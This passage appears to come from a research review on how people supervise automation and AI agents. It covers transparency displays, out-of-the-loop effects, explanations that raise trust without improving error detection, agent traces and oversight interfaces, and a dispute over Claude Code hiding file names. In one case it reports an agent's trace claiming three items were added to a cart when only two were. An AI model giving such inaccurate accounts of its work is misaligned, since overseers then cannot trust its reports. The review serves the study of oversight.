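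### Where the benefits of visibility are mixed

Most of these experiments gave people one well-defined decision and a display built around it. A nuclear control room is much busier, and the automation there does many things at once. In *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2021) tested whether making the automation visible helped operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire plant's control room. It could improve their performance, but the benefit varied with how the designers had done it, so a particular transparent display may not help.

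A systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found 17 controlled experiments in safety-critical fields. Overall, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised agents, transparency seemed to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to workload. The results varied with the task, the kind of agent, and how well designers had integrated the new information into existing displays. With so many differences between them, 17 experiments are too few to show precisely which design suits which job.

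The evidence on workload is also less settled than Mercado and colleagues' result suggests. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier findings that greater transparency raised both trust and workload, and that too much detail slowed people down or distracted them from what mattered.

Their own experiment shows how a little extra detail can be useful. Participants searched buildings that might contain gunmen, and a robot advised them whether to wear light or heavy armour. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but participants in light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds recovering. If the chance of gunmen is $p$, a search in light armour takes $3 + 20p$ seconds on average, so light armour is faster only when $p$ is below 0.2.

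The least transparent version of the robot showed participants only whether it had detected gunmen and which armour it recommended. They couldn't tell whether a report of "absent" meant a 5% chance of gunmen, when light armour is the better choice, or a 30% chance, when it isn't. The next version added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed. Akash and colleagues concluded that a system could improve the team's performance by adjusting its transparency during the task, based on estimates of the person's trust and workload.

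### The out-of-the-loop problem

Automation makes supervision harder in ways that even a good display has to counteract. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, pointed out that designers automate a task because they expect the machine to do it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operator also has to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the work is hardest, despite having had little recent practice. Bainbridge also noted that people can't keep their attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

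Automation can also hide the early signs of a fault. If a pipe begins to leak, a controller may open a valve further to keep the pressure steady, so the pressure gauge reads normal until the valve is fully open. By the time an operator notices the problem, there may be little room left to correct it.

People are "out of the loop" when they are less able to detect a failure and take over because the automation has been doing the work. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with an expert system that handled varying amounts of the decision-making, and then made the system fail. People who had been using full automation took longer to make decisions after the failure. Their understanding of the situation had suffered more than their perception of the basic facts. Endsley and Kiris thought the most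 likely cause was that people had gone from actively working things out to passively receiving information. If so, a clearer display of the same facts would solve only part of the problem.

Conditions on the bridge of the Royal Majesty fit this account. The autopilot's manual warned that operators with little to do might fail to monitor it. The second officer had learned the system mainly by reading manuals and by watching or using it in routine conditions, so he probably had very little practice with malfunctions.

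*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But situation awareness declined, and so did performance when the automation failed. These declines were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

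In an earlier icing study by Sarter and a colleague, some pilots had a status display, which described the icing, and others had a command display, which showed them what to do. Both displays helped when the information was right. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display. A pilot who has a wrong description of the ice still has to work out a response, and may notice while doing so that something doesn't fit.

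Automation can still be worthwhile when it makes recovery worse. Suppose more automation saves 2 minutes on every job that goes well but adds 60 minutes to every job that fails. It saves time overall if fewer than about 3.2% of jobs fail, since $2(1-q) = 60q$ when $q = 2/62$. But this assumes that someone notices each failure. If nobody does, the 60 minutes must be replaced in the calculation by whatever harm the error goes on to cause.

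Some researchers dispute how general the trade-off is. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for it in a realistic nuclear control room and didn't find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Trained crews with a whole plant to look after may stay more involved than laboratory volunteers do. The meta-analysis is good reason to expect people to recover less well from failures when work is highly automated, but the size of the effect probably depends on who they are and what else they are doing.

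### What does not carry over to AI agents

The pilots and control-room crews in these studies had trained for their jobs and knew roughly what normal operation looked like. The hospital analyst may never have run a study like the one she has delegated to the agent. If so, she can't recognise an odd intermediate result by comparing it with hundreds of ordinary ones. Bainbridge's argument implies that she needs more skill to supervise the study than to carry out its routine parts, but people often delegate work because they lack the skill to do it.

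The older systems also had a limited number of important variables, and engineers could list most of them in advance. For example, a relief valve is open or shut, and a ship's position is a latitude and a longitude. Seppelt and Lee could draw the limits of cruise control as a shape because those limits depended on only a few quantities. An open-ended task has no such list, and in the reminder study no extra gauge would have shown that the agent was measuring the wrong outcome.

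The lesson of Three Mile Island applies to the parts of an agent's work whose state can be checked. A tick beside "appointment table updated" may mean only that the agent sent the command. If the surrounding software reads the table back and counts the changed rows, the tick shows what happened to the table. But someone has to build that check, just as someone had to decide what the valve light would measure.

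The designers of a conventional instrument also decide in advance what its readings mean. They can test it against a known state and work through the ways it might fail, as the NTSB wanted manufacturers of bridge systems to do. An agent may write a new account of its work on each run, choosing which events to include and how to describe them, so a test of last week's account is only limited evidence that today's is accurate. The account can also contain the same errors as the work. If an agent misreads code R as "missed", its summary will probably repeat the misreading, much as the Royal Majesty's two position estimates agreed because they came from the same readings.

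The laboratory results may also overstate how many errors people would catch in practice. Mercado and colleagues' agent was wrong in three of eight missions, so participants were often reminded that it needed checking. Supervisors get fewer such reminders from an agent that has been right for months. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, had used a reliable GPS for three and a half years.

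A pilot in icing may have only seconds to respond, but someone supervising an agent can usually pause the run and check its work against something the agent didn't produce. In the reminder study, the analyst could ask two of the clinics for their own monthly counts of missed appointments and compare them with the agent's. If the agent had counted rearranged appointments as missed, its totals would be too high, even if they were consistent with the rest of its work.

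## When does an explanation reassure without informing?

The hospital analyst will probably ask two clinics for their own counts only if she suspects that the agent's figures are wrong. Unlike a dial, an agent can affect that suspicion by describing its work and giving reasons for it. In experiments with travel websites, apartment prices and product reviews, seeing the work or the reasoning sometimes made people think better of a result, or accept it more readily, without making them better at judging it.

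### Visible effort

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) tested whether people value an automated service more when they can see it working. They built a simulated travel website and asked 266 people to search it for the same trip. Some got their results at once, and the rest waited 10 to 60 seconds with a progress bar on screen. Some of those who waited also saw a changing list of the sites the service was supposedly searching, with fares appearing as the search went on. Everyone received the same list of flights and prices.

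They rated the service's value on a seven-point scale, answering questions such as whether it was high quality and whether they would want to use it. The average was 5.36 among people who watched the search and 4.96 among those who saw only the bar, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation.

In a second experiment, 118 people tried two rival sites, one that gave instant results and one that made them wait. When the slower site showed its search, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60. Buell and Norton attribute the effect to gratitude, since people who think a service has worked hard for them feel they owe it something.

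These experiments measured how much people valued a service, and the service's results contained no errors to catch. But the experiments show that a display of activity can improve people's opinion of a result without improving the result. The analyst's list of completed steps and running count of records could have the same effect.

When people can see work being done, the work itself sometimes improves too. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* describes food service experiments in which customers and staff could watch each other. Customer-reported quality rose by 22.2%, and throughput times fell by 19.2%. Customers could have imagined the better quality, but not the shorter times. Staff who could see the customers felt more appreciated for their work, which may be why they worked better. By contrast, a travel site's search runs the same way whether or not the customer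 sees a list of airlines.

Some explanations have the form of a reason but contain no information. Researchers call these placebic explanations, and Eiband and colleagues (2019) studied whether they affect people's trust in AI systems. For example, an agent might end every analysis with "I chose this method because it suits the data". The sentence appears whether the method is right or wrong, so it should not change an analyst's estimate of how likely the method is to be right. If it makes her trust the result more, it has reassured her without informing her.

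### Transparent models and large mistakes

Even accurate information about how a system works can make its errors harder to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. The model multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results. Some participants saw the weights (a "clear" model), while others saw only the predicted price (a "black box"). Some versions of the model used two features, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others used eight, but all of them predicted the same price for almost every apartment.

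The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, which worked well enough for ordinary apartments. The researchers then invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, because the model didn't account for how many bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment could use.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices, some of them without a model. Having any version of the model improved people's estimates for ordinary apartments, but they would have done better by copying its predictions. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best able to anticipate its predictions, yet they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. On the three-bathroom apartment, people with a clear model stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box. A second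 experiment, with 750 people and prices nearer the US average, gave similar results.

The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they learned that they would have a model. The researchers suspected that people who had first studied an apartment on its own were more likely to notice its odd layout, and that the weights had distracted people who saw the apartment and the model together.

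A fourth experiment tested this idea with 800 people and the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with the clear model again corrected the price less than people with the black box. With the message, both groups moved further from the model's price, and the difference between them was no longer significant.

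### Explanations of right and wrong advice

Many researchers had reported that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in those studies the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made people agree with that AI more often would have raised their score, even if it didn't help them spot its mistakes.

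Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people. Some judged whether 50 reviews, either all of beer or all of books, were positive or negative. The others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT questions.

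On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and those who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer did not significantly change accuracy, which was 88%. In both the beer and LSAT tasks, these explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

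As in the earlier comparison of displays, overall accuracy can stay the same even when people catch fewer of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong about only 8 of the 50 beer reviews. If a person misjudges one more of those 8, their accuracy on them falls by 12.5 percentage points, but judging one more of the other 42 correctly keeps their overall accuracy the same.

The confidence score was more informative. In each set of reviews, the AI was wrong on 7 of the 25 recommendations it was less confident about (28%) and 1 of the other 25 (4%). When confidence was low, one kind of explanation also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer. People then agreed with the low-confidence recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to find the right answer after doubting the AI, and they had no warning about the mistake it made with high confidence.

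People nevertheless seemed to like the better explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw explanations written by a person and adapted to the AI's confidence found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The researchers did not test whether this difference was significant. Those explanations would have looked better in a survey, although they did not clearly improve people's decisions.

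### The average across experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

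Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Giving people the AI's explanations or displaying its confidence made no significant difference to these results, and the researchers suggested that the field turn its attention elsewhere.

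Explanations may still have effects that this analysis missed. It measured overall performance, so a gain when the AI's advice was right could cancel a loss when it was wrong, much as it did in the study by Bansal and colleagues. The effect of an explanation may also depend on the kind of AI that gives it, but the analysis had too few studies to test such combinations.

The relative ability of the people and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46 standard deviations over the people. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One of the experiments shows the contrast clearly, because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both tasks:

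| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI's answer. If so, someone who delegates work she couldn't do herself is poorly placed to judge it, with or without an explanation.

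### Why explanations persuade

People may treat the existence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Bansal and colleagues point to earlier psychological research in which people's explanations persuaded others even when the explanations were wrong, and to the theory that listeners assume a speaker is truthful unless something makes them suspicious. This is often sensible, because a colleague who can explain a statistical method clearly is more likely to have used it properly than one who can't. But in the LSAT task, the researchers had written a plausible argument for every answer the AI recommended, right or wrong, so the presence of an argument didn't indicate whether the answer was right.

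Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour overload as the explanation for their results, meaning that people studying the weights had less attention left for the apartment. The fourth experiment supports this, since a message directing attention to the layout removed most of the problem. The first two experiments also support it, because people who saw all eight weights made the largest errors on ordinary apartments, though the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards. "Overload" may be too strong a word for the two-feature model, because its display added only a few numbers. Even a little extra information can apparently distract people from what they need to notice.

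People may also wrongly think they understand the work well enough to judge it because the explanation is easy to follow. The evidence for this is weaker. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, a clear two-feature model and an eight-feature black box were about equally accurate, but people given the clear model were slightly more confident that their model was right, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. However, they did not follow it more closely, and the difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

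### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation of AI advice is useful only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. An accurate account of the system's reasoning may not do that. For instance, a person can see from the apartment model's weights exactly how it reached a price, but not what a buyer would pay.

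A little arithmetic makes the argument clearer. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a chance $p$ that a result is wrong, that accepting a wrong result would cost her $L$, and that a check costing $k$ would reveal the error. If she weighs only these costs, she should check when

$$k < pL$$

Say she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has misread code R, which marks rearranged appointments. Correcting the report later would take her 20 hours, so her expected loss from not checking is 2 hours. If finding the official meaning would take 3 hours, it makes sense for her to accept the agent's reading. But if the agent links to the line in the hospital's data guide that defines R, the check takes five minutes and is worth doing.

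Suppose the agent instead writes a fluent paragraph about why R must mean "missed". Finding the official meaning still takes 3 hours, but the paragraph might persuade her that the chance of an error is only 2%. Her estimate of the expected loss then falls to 24 minutes, so even a half-hour check no longer seems worthwhile. Unlike the link, which lowers $k$, the paragraph lowers only her estimate of $p$, and it would do so whether the agent was right or wrong.

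An explanation is most useful when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task oneself. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this kind of cost-benefit account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). When the task was harder, people used the explanations and overrelied on the AI less than people who saw only its predictions. They used the explanations less and overrelied more when the explanations were harder to understand. Offering a bonus for good performance also reduced overreliance.

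Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that participants gave up some of their pay for an AI's help on a harder task, or for an AI whose explanations were easier to understand. The researchers concluded that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice. If they are right, telling people to be more careful may reduce overreliance less than making the AI's answers quicker to check.

This account explains much of the apparent conflict between the studies. The reviews that Bansal and colleagues used took about 17 seconds each to judge, so an explanation could save little effort. Some people used the highlighted words to skim the review, so they could miss a negative ending after a positive start. The LSAT questions took about a minute each, but checking the written argument for an answer took much of the same reasoning as answering the question. In their comments about using the AI, about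 5% of people given explanations described using them to check its answers, and the figure for the LSAT questions was 2%.

The book reviews were an exception. Explaining the recommended answer raised people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, so they could easily recognise the AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues thought that seeing such clear mistakes might also have taught people to rely on the AI less.

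The effort of checking only partly explains why people miss errors. In the apartment experiments, the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms were always on the screen, so the odd layout was easy to notice, but people with the clear model still adjusted the price too little. They needed a reason to look at the layout, which the warning message gave them. Similarly, an analyst who thinks an error is impossible has no reason to spend even a minute looking for one.

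Fok and Weld also argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever explanation the AI gives. No explanation lets a buyer confirm today what an apartment will sell for next year. A source link in an agent's work may make one claim easy to check but leave other errors hidden. The data guide could settle the meaning of R, but it would not reveal that the software had swapped the day and month in some dates.

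### What later work with language models has found

The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Bansal and their colleagues predate 2025 and all tested advice on single decisions. About 85% of the results in the 2024 meta-analysis also came from tasks where people chose from fixed options. A language model can instead write a long answer that is partly right, and people can accept some of it and change the rest.

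The newer meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, but the overall pattern is similar. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

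This time explanations seemed to matter. The improvement over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI explained its output (p = 0.002). But explanations would also produce this result if they only made people follow a stronger AI more often, a problem Bansal and colleagues identified in earlier studies. The comparison was also exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. The researchers made many such comparisons without adjusting for false positives.

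The researchers also used AI agents to find the papers, select them and extract the data. At each stage, they checked the agents' work on a sample of 30 papers, in what they call a sanity check. An AI agent from another developer checked further samples.

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, studied how people handle wrong text from a language model. In their study, 34 people each completed eight tasks, using the model's suggestions to write customer-support answers based on a reference document. Their answers were worse when the suggestions contained hallucinations, meaning information that the model had made up. People could check the suggestions against the document, but doing so meant finding the relevant passage and comparing it with the suggestion.

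Some of the tasks used cognitive forcing, which prompts people to think before they accept an AI's answer. It improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from hallucinations. People often wrote a correct answer of their own and then added the model's suggestion, even when the two contradicted each other. In a study of single decisions, they would have had to choose one. Here they could keep their own answer and still rely on the model's wrong one, so the customer would receive both.

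## Does watching an agent's steps help people find its errors?

Besides a result and an explanation, an agent can show its supervisor a trace, a step-by-step account of its actions and its stated reasons for them. A mistake that is invisible in a final figure may be obvious in the trace at the step where it happened. If the hospital analyst's agent had listed "read the second clinic's dates as month first", she could have spotted the problem in seconds, but she would have had to find that line among hundreds of others and realise that it was wrong.

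### Errors that survive a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of people checking an agent that uses a web browser. The agent worked inside Magentic-UI, an interface designed for supervision that shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, a live view of the browser, screenshots and a final answer. Users can edit the plan or take over the browser, and the agent asks for approval before doing anything irreversible.

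In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent three jobs at once. It had to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant order, save all of a cooking site's tuna appetizer recipes to a file, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9, the recipes in 5 of 10, and the aquarium savings in 10 of 12.

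Most of the errors were small mistakes in carrying out a sensible plan. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed, one because the interface prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the site's appetizer section, although its heading was on the screen.

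In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added, but the cart contained only two. The participant believed the trace. (A later section covers how far to trust an agent's own account.) Other people noticed something odd and let it go. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

Every participant in this study had a trace, so the study can't show whether the trace helped. It does show that people who had used agents before could miss many errors even with a detailed trace. Most found the trace too long or repetitive. Eight of the 12 also wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, when a long trace is hardest to read.

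### Three shorter versions of the trace

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three condensed displays by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display was a short written account with phrases linked to screenshots. The specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, looked at finished jobs and judged whether the answers were right. They could still open the full trace.

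| Display | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking of the three displays is only suggestive. The first column corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each display had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. People could also answer that they had too little information to decide, which the researchers counted as correct on some tasks but not others.

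One reason to take it seriously is that the specification shows the assumptions and failed searches that ordinary displays leave out. One participant ranked it first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, whereas the other displays suggested unjustified confidence. The specification may also have helped by being harder to follow. People using it went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations, which probably accounts for some of the extra time they took.

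### Why a sensible process is weak evidence

When people accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Six of the 12 said something like this. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Others cited the evidence shown, such as a screenshot for each part of the answer, without noticing that it didn't support the conclusion.

A summary of an agent's steps can look the same whether or not the agent carried them out properly. For example, "Open the site, find the tuna appetizers, save them to a file" could describe either a complete search or one that missed a whole section of the page.

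Some invented numbers show how much a sensible process should count for. Suppose an agent's answers are wrong 20% of the time, and that the process looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Once a supervisor has seen a sensible process, the chance that the answer is wrong is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17$$

If a reviewer starts with a 20% chance that an answer is wrong and the process looks normal, her estimate should fall only to 17%. If the process looks strange, it should rise to 50%, because strange processes are four times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. So reading the steps can be a reasonable way to find a bad plan, but it does little to confirm that a result is good.

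Half of the participants in the study used the agent's steps to find an error or a gap at least once. In one task, the agent had to list hikes in Yellowstone that several people with children had recommended, and one participant noticed that no step checked whether the reviewers had children.

### A clearer interface and misplaced confidence

The third study tested a new interface that linked the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished jobs, four with this interface and four with an ordinary trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

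People judged the agent's answers correctly 73% of the time with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each kind of judgment imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and accepted two more right answers with the new one. People found errors faster with the new interface, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

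Their confidence changed more than their accuracy. They rated it from 1 to 7 after each judgment:

| Judgment | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, rejected | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Wrong answer, accepted | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Right answer, accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 |

With the ordinary trace, people were less sure of the wrong answers they had accepted than of the right ones, so a supervisor could find some of the errors by rechecking the answers she was least sure about. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in both, so their doubts no longer helped identify the errors.

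These estimates are all uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The effect on accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94), which is consistent with anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. The effect on confidence was 0.56 overall (−1.19 to 2.51) and 0.85 for missed errors alone (about 0 to 1.88).

All the participants in the three studies worked for a large technology company, so they don't represent the public. The researchers also wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand. They followed the agent's trace, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. A working product would need software to write these annotations, and that software might add mistakes of its own. On the other hand, many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a real difference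 between the interfaces.

The researchers suspect that the ticks raised people's confidence. What people chose to check may also matter, since most checked parts with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant said they could check whether particular facts were right, but not whether the agent's search had been complete. A trace doesn't help much with checking completeness, because it has no step for a page the agent never opened.

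### Reasoning shown beside an answer

A much larger experiment looked at a simpler kind of trace, the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers a question. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people answered ten LSAT-style reasoning questions with a chatbot's help. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and the third saw the full reasoning and then pressed a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot got exactly five right.

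| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| People's own estimate of that score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The summary made no significant difference to people's scores and the full reasoning lowered them, but both kinds of trace raised trust. The researchers had predicted that both would improve scores.

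Fernandes and colleagues also measured discrimination, in this case how well people could tell their own right answers from their wrong ones. They estimated the chance that a person was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one, where 50% would be guessing. It was 59% with answers only, 59% with summaries and 56% with full reasoning, with no significant differences. Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always saying "50% sure" scores 0.25. All three groups did worse than that on average, scoring 0.29 with answers only, 0.30 with summaries and 0.34 with full reasoning.

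The result for full reasoning needs some caution because that group used gpt-oss-20b, while the summary and answer-only groups used GPT-5. The two models scored the same on these questions but may have written in different styles. The finding that summaries raise trust without raising scores is firmer because it compares two groups that used the same model.

The participants' descriptions suggest why the reasoning helped so little. About 35% of the full-reasoning group and 28% of the summary group said they mainly took their answers from the AI. Only 21% and 29%, respectively, described working out an answer first and then comparing it with the AI's. People who haven't worked out their own answer can't use a trace to find where the AI's reasoning differs from theirs, so they can judge only whether the text sounds convincing.

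These were also self-contained puzzles, and the traces contained only arguments. An agent's trace can also record which files it opened and which pages it visited, and a supervisor may be able to check those records against what she already knows.

### Watching while the agent works

A supervisor can also follow an agent's steps during the run, while errors are still easy to correct. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily, and ten of them often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. One had seen an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. But participants mostly found the traces illegible, and one regularly failed to notice that a run had finished, even while watching for it. Another, who had no technical background, couldn't judge the steps at all and said, "I basically trust it."

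Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a panel that sits beside the agent's chat. A second AI model reads the agent's run as it happens and lists decisions the user never specified, along with ideas to explore. In a test, 16 people made short videos or simple web tools, once with Sidecar and once without. Their waits for the agent typically lasted a little over a minute.

Six participants said the Sidecar panel helped them notice an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One of them realised that the agent was building the wrong sort of game and intervened. Without Sidecar, the same participant didn't understand what the agent was doing until they saw the finished screen. Participants spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it. But their median rating of mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5 out of 7.

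The study shows that Sidecar kept people's attention on the task, but it didn't count the errors they caught or missed, so it doesn't show that they judged the work better. Many participants said they looked at the panel more than at the agent's code. That could be worthwhile if the panel lists the decisions that matter, but it might make errors the panel leaves out harder to catch.

### Pausing at each step

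Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, argue that people should take part in the work as it happens instead of reviewing it afterwards. Their agent, Pista, pauses whenever it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. It explains what it did and shows the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills. The user can ask questions, correct that step alone, or try an alternative without losing the original.

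Seeing an agent's steps makes some errors much easier to find. If a formula adds up the wrong column, the user can see the mistake by reading one line instead of testing hundreds of cells. Users also have more reason to check the steps because they can correct one without rerunning the whole job.

Sixteen people did one spreadsheet task with Pista and another with an ordinary version of the same agent, which made all its changes at once and wrote a summary. With Pista, people's explanations of what the agent had done included more relevant points (an average of 4.4, compared with 2.9), and their instructions were less than half as long. They also rated Pista more helpful and said they trusted it more.

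The results for errors were less impressive. Sessions with Pista turned up an average of 2.12 problems, compared with 1.75 without it. Sabouri and colleagues don't report this difference as significant, and the count includes problems detected by the tool as well as by people. The finished spreadsheets met 53% of the requirements with Pista and 50% without. Participants described particular mistakes they would otherwise have missed, so step-by-step review may well help, but the study was too small to show by how much. It also couldn't separate the effect of seeing the steps from that of being able to change them.

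Greater trust may also have made people less vigilant. One participant said that trusting Pista more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Both versions of the agent were equally capable, so greater reliability didn't justify checking less.

Pausing also requires someone to be there. If the analyst's 72-hour study stopped every ten minutes, she would have to respond 432 times, including at night. A supervisor who comes back at the end instead needs help checking the finished answer. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a tool that lets users explore the evidence for a web agent's answer after the run. Its 14-person evaluation compares the tool with an ordinary chat that gives the answer and links to the sources. Participants see the agent's list of steps in both cases, so the comparison tests what the evidence adds to that list.

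### The file names in Claude Code

In February 2026, programmers argued publicly over a much smaller piece of information, the file names shown by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent used to show the name of each file it read. WXLCKNO's *Claude Code Update Removes File Path Visibility, Sparking User Backlash* describes how version 2.1.20 replaced these details with lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern", which users could expand by pressing a key.

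Briefly's *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it* summarises how developers said the file names had helped them. They could see at once whether the agent was reading the right material, and interrupt it before it wasted tokens, the units of text that determine what a run costs. They could also check that it wasn't opening files it should leave alone, and look back through a conversation to see what it had based its work on. One developer said that on a complex project, knowing what Claude was reading "helps me catch mistakes early".

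According to a defence of the change quoted in Briefly, a simpler screen would let people focus on "what matters", meaning code changes and command output. Anthropic also offered a verbose mode, which shows more detail. Users on Hacker News, replying under a comment by bcherny (Boris, a member of the Claude Code team), said this was no substitute for the file names. They had wanted one short line for each file, and now had to choose between too little detail and too much. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) reports that an open-source tool for observing the agent's work soon appeared.

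Anthropic had some reason to think that most users wouldn't miss the file names. Explaining a separate change, which hid the model's reasoning, bcherny wrote that "most people don't look at it". But people may ignore reasoning and still use file names, because a developer who knows the project can read a file name in a second and compare it with the file the agent ought to be using. Reasoning takes longer to read and, as the LSAT experiment suggests, may persuade people without helping them judge.

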